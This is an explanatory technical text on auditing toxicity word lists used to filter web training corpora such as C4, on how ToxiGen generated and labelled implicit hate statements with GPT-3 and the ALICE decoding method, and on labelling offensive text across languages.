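Precision varies as much as recall. In their earlier study of machine translation, Costa-jussà and colleagues translated 472,991 English sentences and searched the results for toxic words that the translation had added. The sentences were built from templates, so "I am a disabled parent" also appeared with hundreds of other descriptions in place of "disabled". Native-speaking linguists then read every flagged sentence in seven languages, including Chinese in both scripts.

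| Language | Flagged sentences | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0% |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 0% |
| French | 898 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 0.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 5.9% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 35.8% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 29 | 59.2% |
| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | – | – |

The last column gives the share of flagged sentences that are harmless. The study calls this a false positive rate, a term that usually means the share of harmless sentences that are flagged. Precision is 100% minus the figure in the column, so it is 100% for Spanish and about 41% for simplified Chinese.

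The Spanish figure is hard to reconcile with the Spanish list's precision of 0.41 on speech, but the templates probably explain the difference. Each description appears in about 780 sentences, so one bad translation can produce hundreds of correct flags, and the 1,827 correct flags may come from only a few words. When the researchers repeated the check on a set of formal sentences, the lists flagged few items, and the linguists confirmed only five as toxic: four in Kinyarwanda, one in simplified Chinese and none in Spanish.

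The linguists also read between 255 and 280 unflagged sentences per language to look for misses. They found none in five of the eight sets, and the highest rate was 2.9%, in French. The rates were this low because the linguists were told to report a miss only if the sentence contained another form of a word already on the list, such as a missing plural, and to ignore anything else they found toxic. The check was a good test of whether the lists had enough word forms, but a list could pass it and still miss every insult outside its vocabulary.

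### Which pages C4 lost

The research so far concerns lists that translators wrote to detect toxicity. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examined the effects of the Shutterstock list, which developers used to filter the English C4 training corpus. The paper rebuilt the corpus without the word filter and compared the two versions.

The filter cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of 21%. Removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. This is expected when a single listed word is enough to remove a page, because a long page has more chances to contain one. A limit on the share of listed words, such as the one Gold and colleagues use, would probably have kept many of these longer documents.

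To find out what the removed pages were about, the researchers took a random sample of 100,000 and had a program sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics, and the appendix also lists religion, gaming and infant care. Some of the other groups consisted of hate speech, so the remaining 69% of pages were not all harmless, but the filter also removed a lot of text that had nothing to do with its purpose.

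The researchers then looked at which groups of people the removed pages mentioned. They searched for 22 sets of identity terms and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each mention and removal:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

If mentioning a group had no connection with removal, the fraction would be 1 and the PMI would be 0. Suppose the filter removes 7.6% of all pages but 30.4% (an invented figure) of those that mention some group. The fraction is then 4, so pages mentioning the group are four times as likely to be removed as pages in general. In C4, terms for sexual orientation such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual" had the highest PMI, above terms for race and ethnicity.

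A high PMI does not prove that the removals were mistakes, since "lesbian" is also a common word on pornographic sites. The researchers read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. With such a small sample, the true shares could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Even so, a substantial minority of the removals were wrong, and most of the others were what the filter was meant to catch.

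The largest differences were between varieties of English. A statistical model trained on 60 million tweets with known US locations estimated which variety each document most resembled. The filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. One reason may be that some listed words are slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves without hostility.

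These percentages may be inaccurate because the model learned from tweets and may misjudge long web pages. They also don't show how many removals were wrong, since nobody read the removed documents in each variety to see how many were harmless. The word filter cannot be the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. Such documents make up 0.07% of the final corpus, and undoing the 42% loss would raise their share only to about 0.11%. Most of the shortage arose before the word filter, either on the web itself or in the earlier steps. The loss still matters because the variety was already so rare.

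The filter also affected T5's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Its English vocabulary came from the filtered corpus, so it had no token for "sex" and split the word into "s" and "ex".

The researchers concluded that nobody should use word lists to filter web corpora. Their evidence is strong against C4's method, which removes a whole page if it contains any word on an unrevised list. It is weaker against word lists in general, because they did not test a milder rule or an edited list, or check whether a classifier would have done better on the same pages.

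### Seven filters on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier made that comparison in the survey described earlier. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 release of Common Crawl. A program found people's names in these documents and looked up their gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people, built largely from Wikidata, the structured counterpart of Wikipedia. The study uses "post-colonial" to mean, roughly, people from formerly colonised countries or from minorities in the West such as African Americans.

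The researchers then ran seven filters over the text around these names. Two were word lists: the Shutterstock list and a shortened version of Hatebase, a collection of hate speech terms. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective API, the open-source program profanity-check, and the fastText classifier used for Dolma. The last two were quality filters, which keep documents that resemble a trusted source, whether or not the text is toxic. One used Wikipedia as its source, and the other used OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

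The table gives the percentage of mentions of each group that each filter removed:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| fastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
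| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The Shutterstock list removed far more mentions than any other toxicity filter, and it removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. Two of the classifiers had an even larger relative gap. The fastText classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men, and profanity-check more than four times as often. Replacing the list with either of these classifiers would therefore have reduced the total loss without making it more even between women and men.

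Stranisci and Hardmeier write that these five filters always removed women at a higher rate than men. Their figures support this with two exceptions. Perspective API removed post-colonial men and women at the same rate, and the Hatebase list removed post-colonial men at a higher rate (0.6%) than Western women (0.5%). The Perspective figures also rest on very few cases, since the 0.11% of post-colonial women it removed is about six mentions in a sample.

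Origin had no consistent effect. The Hatebase list removed post-colonial people more often than Western people of the same gender, while the Shutterstock list did the opposite.

Choosing between the two lists means choosing whether to filter pornography or racism and misogyny. The five Shutterstock entries that matched most often were "sex", "porn", "nude", a vulgar word for the buttocks, and a vulgar noun that is also a short form of Richard. The last one probably inflated the figures for men, because every sentence in the test names somebody. The top Hatebase entries included "slave", "blacks", a slur for lesbians, and "married to", which would match many ordinary biographies. Either list will also catch a good deal of history and family news.

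The classifiers also disagreed, some more than others. Perspective API flagged only 459 sentences, and profanity-check also flagged 90% of these and fastText 77%. But profanity-check flagged 2,155 sentences in total and fastText 2,649, and profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText did. Both programs are supposed to detect toxic text, so a developer testing a word list cannot treat the output of either as the correct answer.

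The quality filters removed much more text, but they removed a smaller share of harmful sentences than of sentences overall. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that a list or classifier had flagged as harmful. (The 90.5% is from the article's table; its text says 93.5%.) The OpenWebText version kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the harmful ones. Harmful sentences therefore made up a slightly larger share of the corpus after either filter, with a relative increase of about a quarter for the OpenWebText version.

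The researchers did not ask anyone to read the removed sentences, so they cannot tell how many of the removals were mistakes. Among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, the most frequent occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most frequent occupations of Western women in the unfiltered text. For post-colonial women, "model" was similarly overrepresented. The occupations of the removed men were much like those of men in general. Part of the gender gap thus comes from removing pornography, which developers usually want to do, and the researchers acknowledge that this is not necessarily harmful. The database also favours Western men and covers only well-known people, so the results may not apply to mentions of ordinary people.

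### Which removals people would reverse

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that tested the same two lists and two classifiers on English web sentences that mention gender or origin. One classifier came from Dolma, and the other was a version of BERT trained on abusive Reddit posts. The follow-up also added human readers, two linguistics students who read 500 of the sentences. The researchers asked them whether they would remove each sentence and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it, rather than whether it was toxic.

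The students would have kept 88.5% of the text the filters flagged. Their most common reason was that the text contained practical information. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. Other reasons included keeping a political viewpoint in the corpus and keeping a group of people visible.

The 88.5% is probably too high as an estimate for a whole corpus. The researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, which are likely to be the doubtful cases. The students gave the same answer for 85% of sentences, but because most answers were "keep", their agreement corrected for chance was only moderate (0.46 on Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators). Their question was also more permissive than the one most annotators get, because someone can find a sentence offensive and still want it in a training corpus.

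The study also reports how often each filter flagged sentences about different groups. The Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The Hatebase list flagged women and men equally, at 6.0%, and flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people because it has no terms for transgender people. These rates are so high because the researchers calculated them only within the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They therefore show which filter was responsible for the flags on each group. Estimating how likely an ordinary sentence about a transgender person is to be removed would also require the unflagged sentences.

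To look for misses, the researchers ran three guardrails, models that screen chatbot requests and answers, over 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. One guardrail classed 2,948 of them, about 1%, as toxic or as harmful to the way a group is represented. A model made these labels, and the students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged in their own sample, so most of the 2,948 may not be real misses, but they are a good place to start looking.

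Stranisci and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a word list publish how often it flags text about different groups. This would take little effort and would have warned users of the Shutterstock list years earlier.

### A short audit for a new list

A team with a new list can combine the best parts of these studies into one check, which it should run separately in each language:

1. **Test the matching program.** Put each entry into an ordinary sentence, including once before a comma, and confirm that the program finds it. This should expose a list that cannot match anything because the program splits the words wrongly.
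2. **Draw a random sample from the corpus.** Do not use the list to choose the texts, since this makes recall look too high. Apply the exact rule planned for the real filter and record which entries matched, as well as how many documents and how many words it removed.
3. **Check the busiest entries.** For each entry that removes a lot of text, ask a native speaker to read about 50 of the removals. Delete the entry if most are harmless, or replace it with a longer phrase.
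4. **Read a random sample of all removals.** Have two people judge each text and ask both whether it is toxic and whether they would remove it. The answers can differ widely.
5. **Look for misses in the unflagged text.** Count everything the readers find toxic, not only missing forms of listed words. Read a random sample first, then a second set that a classifier considers suspicious, and keep the two results apart.
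6. **Compare groups.** Calculate removal rates for texts that mention different groups and, where possible, for different dialects. Use all the texts in the sample as the base, including those that the filter left alone.

For the last step, *AboutMe* (2024) offers an alternative to guessing from a page's dialect who wrote it. It uses what website owners say about themselves on their "about" pages, such as their occupation and location, to show whose sites a filter removes. The paper tested ten filters for quality and English, not word lists, but the same method would work for a list in any language where enough sites have such pages.

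The fifth step is the hardest because toxic text is rare in most corpora. Suppose the list flags 10,000 documents in a corpus of a million, 7,000 of them correctly. The readers check 300 random unflagged documents and find nothing toxic. By a common rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size), up to about 1% of the 990,000 unflagged documents could still be toxic, which would mean as many as 9,900 misses. The list's recall could therefore be anywhere between 41% and 100%.

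Reading 3,000 documents instead of 300 and again finding nothing would raise the lower figure to about 88%, but few teams can read that many in dozens of languages. With less work, a team can also run the list over a separate collection of texts that people have already judged toxic, including many without profanity. This test can show which kinds of toxic text the list misses, but not how common misses are in the corpus.

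## How to make labelled examples of implicit hate, following ToxiGen

Examples of toxic text without profanity show what a word list misses and can train a classifier to catch it, but they are hard to collect. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic, so a team that labels random posts spends most of its money on harmless ones. Searching for slurs and swear words finds toxic posts much faster, but mostly explicit ones. ElSherief and colleagues found swear words in 70% and 74% of the hateful tweets in two well-known datasets that researchers had gathered with the help of offensive terms.

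*Implicitly Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) describes problems with two other ways of searching. Large random samples contain some abuse, but most of it is explicit, either because explicit abuse is more common or because annotators notice it more readily. Searching by topic finds more implicit abuse, but a classifier trained on the results can learn to treat the topic itself as a sign of abuse. If "football" appears only in the abusive posts of a collection, for example, the classifier can learn to flag football. It will then score well on other posts from the same collection and badly everywhere else.

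### Two collections of human-written posts

Sap and colleagues collected 44,671 English posts from places where hostility is common: Reddit forums for offensive jokes, a collection of microaggressions, earlier sets of abusive tweets, and hate communities such as Stormfront. Three crowd workers in the United States or Canada judged whether each post could offend anyone, whether its author meant to offend, and whether it was sexual. Workers who thought a post could offend also said whether it targeted a group, named the group, and wrote out what the post implied about it. For the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the implied statement is that women are less qualified.

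Writing out the implication takes longer than ticking a box, but it lets a reviewer check whether the worker understood the hint.

Pairs of workers agreed on offensiveness 76% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed 94% of the time on whether the author belonged to the targeted group, but alpha was only 0.17. About 5% of the answers to that question were "yes", and two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. A team that labels something rare should therefore report a chance-corrected measure such as alpha alongside the percentage.

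The Implicit Hate Corpus, which ElSherief and colleagues built from the tweets of American hate groups, has finer labels. Three crowd workers sorted each tweet into explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. All three agreed on 45.6% of the tweets, and at least two on 95.3%. When crowd workers tried to sort the implicit tweets into the six classes described earlier, agreement was below 30%, so the researchers trained three research assistants instead. After seven practice rounds, the assistants reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, and 0.55 in a later check. They also rejected about 15% of the tweets that most crowd workers had called implicit hate, leaving 4,153 of 4,909.

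Some classes were tiny. The threat class, for example, had only 57 texts. To find more examples, the researchers trained a classifier on the existing labels, ran it over 364,300 unlabelled tweets and gave the assistants a sample of the tweets it put in the three rare classes. They also added posts from two other collections, including Social Bias Frames. This brought the number of threats to 666 and the total number of implicitly hateful texts to 6,346.

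However, expanding the rare classes this way may have made them easier to detect. ElSherief and colleagues' best classifier for telling implicit hate from harmless text missed 5.5% of threats, 9.3% of irony and 12.3% of statements that a group is inferior, the three classes they had expanded. It missed 36.3% of incitement and 29.6% of white grievance. They had warned that examples found by a classifier may be easier than others.

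Social Bias Frames has a different weakness, which is that a classifier can succeed on it by recognising a joke format or the names of groups. Wiegand and colleagues read 500 of its abusive posts that contained no listed word and found that 41% were jokes, most of them a question followed by a short answer. More than 80% of the posts in this format were abusive. So are 94% of the posts that mention Jews, 88% of those that mention Muslims and 67% of those that mention women. A filter trained on such data could remove ordinary pages about Jewish life along with antisemitic ones. Wiegand and colleagues recommend collecting harmless texts that resemble the abusive ones, and building smaller datasets for each type of implicit abuse.

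### Generating the statements

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, followed the first half of that advice on a large scale by having a language model, GPT-3, write both the toxic and the harmless examples. Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Choose the groups.** ToxiGen covers 13: Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican, Middle Eastern and LGBTQ+ people, women, and people with mental or physical disabilities.
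2. **Collect demonstration sentences.** The researchers took harmless sentences about each group from blogs and news articles, and implicitly toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They fed these to the model, read the output and added the best new sentences to the set. Each set grew to between 20 and 50 sentences, with one toxic and one benign set per group, or 26 in all.
3. **Build a prompt.** A program draws five sentences at random from one set, puts each on its own line after a hyphen, and adds a final hyphen with nothing after it.
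4. **Generate.** GPT-3 continues the list with one new sentence. The program draws five sentences afresh for the next one.
5. **Label.** The new statement gets the label of the set that its demonstrations came from, toxic or benign.

ToxiGen's method produced 274,186 statements averaging about 90 characters, with between 10,000 and 12,000 toxic statements and as many benign ones for each group. The balance matters more than the size because, if half the statements about Muslims are harmless, a classifier can't identify the toxic ones just by flagging every mention of Muslims.

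ToxiGen acknowledges that its choice of groups reflects an American view of who faces prejudice. Translating the dataset would keep that view and add no local targets or stereotypes, so a team working elsewhere would do better to reuse the procedure with its own groups and demonstrations.

### How ALICE makes harder examples

For 260,012 of the statements, the researchers used ordinary sampling, in which the model picks each next word at random from the likeliest candidates. Nothing in this process makes the results difficult for a classifier. For the other 14,174, they used a method called ALICE, which consults a toxicity classifier while GPT-3 is still writing. It scores each possible next word like this:

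score = λ_L × log p_LM(next word | text so far) + λ_C × log p_CLF(text so far + next word)

The terms are:

- **p_LM** is the probability that the language model gives to the word after the text so far. It keeps the sentence fluent and close to the demonstrations.
- **p_CLF** is the probability that the classifier gives to the class the researchers want it to choose, once the sentence includes the new word. The classifier was HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language.
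- **λ_L and λ_C** are weights that set how much each part counts. The researchers set both to 0.5.

With equal weights, the ranking depends on the product of the two probabilities. In an example with invented numbers, the demonstrations are toxic, the researchers want the classifier to choose "benign", and two words are possible. GPT-3 gives word A a probability of 0.20 and word B 0.10. The classifier gives the sentence a 0.30 probability of being benign with word A and 0.90 with word B. The products are 0.06 and 0.09, and the scores, which are half the natural logarithms of the products, are −1.41 and −1.20. ALICE therefore ranks word B higher, although GPT-3 alone would pick word A more often. ALICE keeps the ten best partial sentences at each step and stops after at most 30 tokens.

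The researchers used ALICE to generate toxic statements that the classifier would miss, by combining toxic demonstrations with a reward for the benign class. They also used it to generate harmless statements that the classifier would wrongly flag, by combining benign demonstrations with a reward for the toxic class.

With the first combination, ALICE may produce a harmless sentence with a toxic label, because the easiest way to get a benign score from the classifier is to write something benign.

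### What the annotators judged

Hartvigsen and colleagues chose 792 statements as a test set, leaving out any that closely resembled a training statement. Three annotators rated each one. The researchers had approved 156 crowd workers experienced in labelling toxic language, but only 51 took part. Based on the reported percentages, five of the 51 identified as Black, two as Hispanic, two as Asian and three as LGBTQ+, so most statements about a group probably had no annotator from that group.

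The form asked nine things about each statement:

- whether a person or an AI system had written it
- how harmful it would seem to anyone if an AI system had written it
- how harmful it would seem if a person had written it
- whether it expressed a positive stereotype, such as that all Asians are good at maths
- how far the writer intended harm
- whether it contained or hinted at anything sexual
- whether it referred to the stated group, and to which others
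- how it referred to them, for example by judging their morals
- whether it claimed to be factual

ToxiGen bases the label only on two questions about how harmful the statement would seem, one supposing that a machine wrote it and the other that a person did. Annotators answer both on a scale from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very offensive or abusive), and ToxiGen uses the higher score. A score below 3 means non-toxic, 3 means ambiguous and anything above 3 means toxic. An annotator who scores a statement 2 if written by a machine and 4 if written by a person has therefore labelled it toxic. The supposed author made no significant difference to the scores, and for 90.5% of the statements, most annotators thought the author was human.

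All three annotators chose the same class for 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed on 93%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.46 and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64. These measures are usually almost equal when classes are unordered, so ToxiGen probably used a version of alpha that treats "toxic" and "ambiguous" as closer together than "toxic" and "non-toxic".

The table compares these labels with those of the two human-written collections:

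| | Social Bias Frames | Implicit Hate Corpus | ToxiGen test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 44,671 posts | About 19,000 tweets | 792 generated statements |
| Main question | Could this offend anyone? | Is this explicit hate, implicit hate or neither? | How harmful would this seem to anyone? |
| Annotators per text | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Result | 44.8% of answers "offensive" | 26% implicit hate, 5% explicit | 30% toxic, 4% ambiguous |
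| Agreement | Alpha 0.51 | Intraclass correlation 0.62 | Alpha 0.64 |

The intraclass correlation of 0.62 is not comparable with the alphas because it is a different measure. Annotators also answered different questions. An insult to a single person counts as offensive in Social Bias Frames but not as hate in the Implicit Hate Corpus, which requires an attack on a protected characteristic. A team that merges the collections has to decide what to do with such posts.

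Moderate agreement between annotators is normal in this work. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.56 for its own toxicity labels, which six students produced, and cites 0.46 for an earlier collection. But some of the disagreement is only apparent. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators reviewed the comments on which their answers differed. Their answers had been identical for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and accepted some differing answers as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Such a review is worthwhile for a small test set, where each label has a larger effect on the results.

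### Most of the labels come from the prompt

People also labelled 8,960 of ToxiGen's training statements. With the test set, that brings the total labelled by people to about 9,750, less than 4% of the dataset. The label on each of the other 264,000 or so statements indicates only which demonstrations GPT-3's prompt contained.

The researchers checked how often people agreed with these labels, first with 250 statements and then with the 8,960. For the smaller check they took 125 prompts and generated one statement from each with ordinary sampling and one with ALICE. The table shows the share of labels that annotators confirmed:

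| Sample | Method | Toxic labels confirmed | Benign labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 statements | Ordinary sampling | 67.7% | 95.2% |
| 250 statements | ALICE | 40.3% | 92.1% |
| 8,960 statements | Ordinary sampling | 57.9% | 90.0% |
| 8,960 statements | ALICE | 66.9% | 93.2% |

The benign labels are fairly reliable, but the toxic ones are not. In the smaller check, ALICE made many would-be toxic statements harmless, as the formula would suggest. Statements meant to be toxic averaged 2.97 on the five-point scale with ALICE and 3.75 with ordinary sampling. In the larger sample, however, ALICE's statements scored higher than those from ordinary sampling. Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, since both differences are large for their sample sizes, but it may have occurred because the two methods did not use the same prompts in the larger sample. The larger sample better represents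 the released data, because the researchers drew it at random from the training statements.

ToxiGen has about 137,000 statements labelled toxic. At the rates in the larger sample, annotators would decline to call roughly 57,000 of them toxic. A classifier trained on these labels learns to flag many harmless remarks about minorities, which is the problem Hartvigsen and colleagues set out to fix. They also report in their summary that annotators labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech. That figure covers only statements the annotators had already judged toxic, so it doesn't measure how many of the toxic labels are right.

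Human annotators can also miss harmful text. They labelled one message harmless even though it thanked an online movement that the researchers describe as misogynistic. The annotators probably did not recognise the movement's acronym.

### What the figure of 98.2% implicit measures

Hartvigsen and colleagues counted a ToxiGen statement as implicit if it contained no word from a public profanity list, from which they had removed ambiguous entries such as "bloody". By this measure, 98.2% of the statements are implicit. Since the researchers had chosen demonstrations without profanity or slurs, the figure mainly shows that GPT-3 imitated the demonstrations.

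The overall share of ToxiGen statements without a listed word includes the benign half of the dataset, and a harmless sentence without swear words is not implicit hate. Among statements with a toxic label, the share ranges from 93.9% for those about Asian people to 99.8% for those about people with mental disabilities, but many of these statements are not actually toxic. According to the human labels, about three in ten ToxiGen statements are toxic, nearly all of them implicitly.

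Any such figure depends heavily on the list. Three groups have measured the share of abusive tweets that contain no listed word in the same older collection, which was gathered by searching for racist and sexist terms. ElSherief and colleagues got 82.4% with one list. Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, got 71.7% with a lexicon of 1,800 offensive terms, and Wiegand and colleagues got 55.6% with a third list. Wiegand and colleagues then read samples of posts without a match from five collections and found that, on average, 14.5% contained an abusive word missing from their list.

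### How much the generated examples help

To see whether ToxiGen improves detection, Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned two existing classifiers on it, using the prompt labels. They tested them on their own test set and on three collections of human-written text. One of these, DynaHate, consists largely of posts that people wrote to fool a classifier. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is guessing:

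| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen test set | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Every score rose, which is good evidence that training on generated text helps a classifier judge human writing, even when the labels are noisy, but the gains are modest. After training, HateBERT ranks a random hateful tweet from the Implicit Hate Corpus above a random harmless one two times in three, compared with 96% of the time for statements in ToxiGen's own test set. The most likely reason for the gap is that the same model generated the test and training statements from the same kind of demonstrations. A team that tests a classifier only on generated text will therefore overestimate how well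 it works on human writing.

These results come from a small part of ToxiGen. The researchers reduced the number of ordinarily sampled statements to match the number from ALICE, then combined the two sets, for a total of at most about 28,000. Training HateBERT on either set alone hardly improved its score on the Implicit Hate Corpus, which reached 0.60 with ALICE and 0.61 with ordinary sampling. Training on both raised the score to 0.67, but the combined set is twice as large, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from variety and how much from size.

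### Cleaned and relabelled versions

Hartvigsen and colleagues trained a classifier on the 8,960 human-labelled statements, ran it over all of ToxiGen and released its score for each statement. These model-made labels may correct some errors in the prompt labels, but they will also repeat whatever the 51 annotators overlooked.

Others keep only the human-labelled part. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) narrowed about 10,000 statements to the 6,541 on which all annotators agreed about the target group. This removes statements that name the wrong group or none, but annotators may still disagree about whether a remaining statement is toxic. ToxiGen is still used to test models. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes 940 of its statements in an evaluation of models adapted to Wolof, a West African language.

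Merging datasets can make the labels worse. In *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection*, Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025) tried a compilation of seven datasets that includes ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus. Some texts labelled non-abusive were plainly abusive, such as a post expressing delight at a video of a Black child being beaten. Jaremko et al. suspect that the teams behind the seven datasets followed different guidelines.

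Almohaimeed and colleagues used a language model to correct selected training labels. They trained BERT on a general collection of harmful posts and tested it on 500 examples that two experts had prepared with GPT-4o. For each mistake, they found the most similar training posts that carried the label BERT had wrongly predicted, since these had probably misled it, and had GPT-4o label them again. They report that this raised F1 by 12.9 points over training on the original data.

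They also tried to create implicit examples by having another model, Llama-3 70B, rewrite 51,000 explicit posts to remove the open abuse. BERT failed to learn from the result until they rewrote only the posts it had misclassified. They suggest that a small model may not be able to learn from a set made up mostly of remarks that even people struggle to recognise as harmful.

Getting a model to write toxic statements, as ToxiGen's procedure requires, may be harder now than in 2022. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for statements about 34 identity groups. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, the two newest OpenAI models in the study, declined most requests and produced no hateful text. Some open models still complied, so the method is still possible, but a team can no longer rely on the strongest model to write its examples.

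### How recent models score on implicit hate

The classifiers of 2021 and 2022 were much weaker than current language models, which can judge a text from instructions alone. Jaremko and colleagues tested GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 on three English sets, each covering one kind of implicit abuse and including closely matched harmless sentences. With ten examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 82 on stereotypes about groups, 78 on euphemistic insults and 75 on insulting comparisons. A single human annotator, measured against the majority of five, reached 82, 78 and 78 on the same sets.

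For the stereotypes, splitting the question into simpler ones worked even better. A model first answered whether the sentence describes a habit or a single event, then whether it presents the group as wrongdoers and whether it presents the group as rejecting common norms. A fixed rule counted the sentence as abusive if it described a habit and presented the group in either of these ways. The rule scored 86 with GPT-4's answers and 78 with people's answers to the same questions.

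ToxiGen gives a less flattering picture of a later model. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 600 of the human-labelled statements, 100 for each of six groups:

| Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 42% | 2.3% |
| Instructions with examples | 51% | 3.5% |
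| Reasoning step by step | 59% | 4.5% |
| Consulting a second agent | 75% | 3.1% |

With instructions only, the model caught 75% of the toxic statements about Black people but only 22% of those about Asian people. In the best method, the model could consult a second copy of itself, given Wikipedia articles about the group, about doubtful cases. Recall for statements about Asian people rose to 68%. However, the system received the name of the target group with each statement, and web pages don't include that label. The system also still missed a rhetorical question about why women keep fighting when they already have the vote.

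*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) similarly uses a language model to write background information about a post before a classifier labels it.

Older models can do better than newer ones at this task. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) compares Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4, and finds that GPT-4, the oldest, does best on English sets and DeepSeek-V3 does best on Chinese ones. Training also affects how readily a model flags text. In *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection*, Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025) found that models tuned to follow instructions flag too little text as abusive, while models tuned on human feedback flag too much. Giving the model each label's frequency reduced the over-flagging.

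Becker and colleagues more recently compared model labels with human labels, though on model-written texts that include a lot of explicit hate. GPT-5-mini flagged 92% of the texts that people had labelled hateful, and 82% of the texts it flagged were hateful by the human labels. Most of its errors were harmless texts that it labelled hateful. Its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians, but about 0.75 for those about Asian people and 0.76 for those about Black people. A team that uses such a model to label training data should therefore have people check a sample for each group, since the labels can be much worse for one group even when the overall score is good.

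## How to label offensive text across languages and cultures

ToxiGen and the two collections of posts that preceded it are in English and mostly reflect American targets and stereotypes. A team that needs labels for Thai, Hausa or Singaporean English can translate one of these datasets, pay native speakers to rewrite it for their own culture, or collect new text locally.

### Translating, rewriting or collecting

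Translation is the cheapest option because the labels come with the texts, but the result still reflects the culture it came from. Lee, Jung and Oh (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers are Culturally Insensitive*, trained one classifier on Korean posts, one on English and one on Arabic. They then translated each test set by machine into the other two languages and ran the classifiers for those languages on the translations. The table shows the share of hateful posts that each classifier missed:

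| Origin of the posts | Korean classifier | English classifier | Arabic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 32% | 76% | 91% |
| English | 77% | 18% | 91% |
| Arabic | 90% | 83% | 39% |

The English classifier missed a post telling women who want equality to accept conscription too, a familiar jibe in South Korea, where only men have to serve. The Arabic classifier caught none of the Korean posts that attacked LGBTQ people, probably because its training set contained no such attacks. The researchers discarded the worst translations, and about 70% of a sample of the rest conveyed the original meaning. They found no correlation between translation quality and the classifiers' F1 scores, and thought the errors likely came from differences in targets, social background and standards of hate. A filter trained on translated American posts would therefore probably miss a lot of Korean or Arabic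 hate.

Translation can also make harmless text look toxic. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a test with English prompts selected for being harmless. After translation, about 5% more prompts scored as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other ten languages. The translations or the scoring could have caused this, so a team that copies English labels onto translations should have native speakers check a sample in each language.

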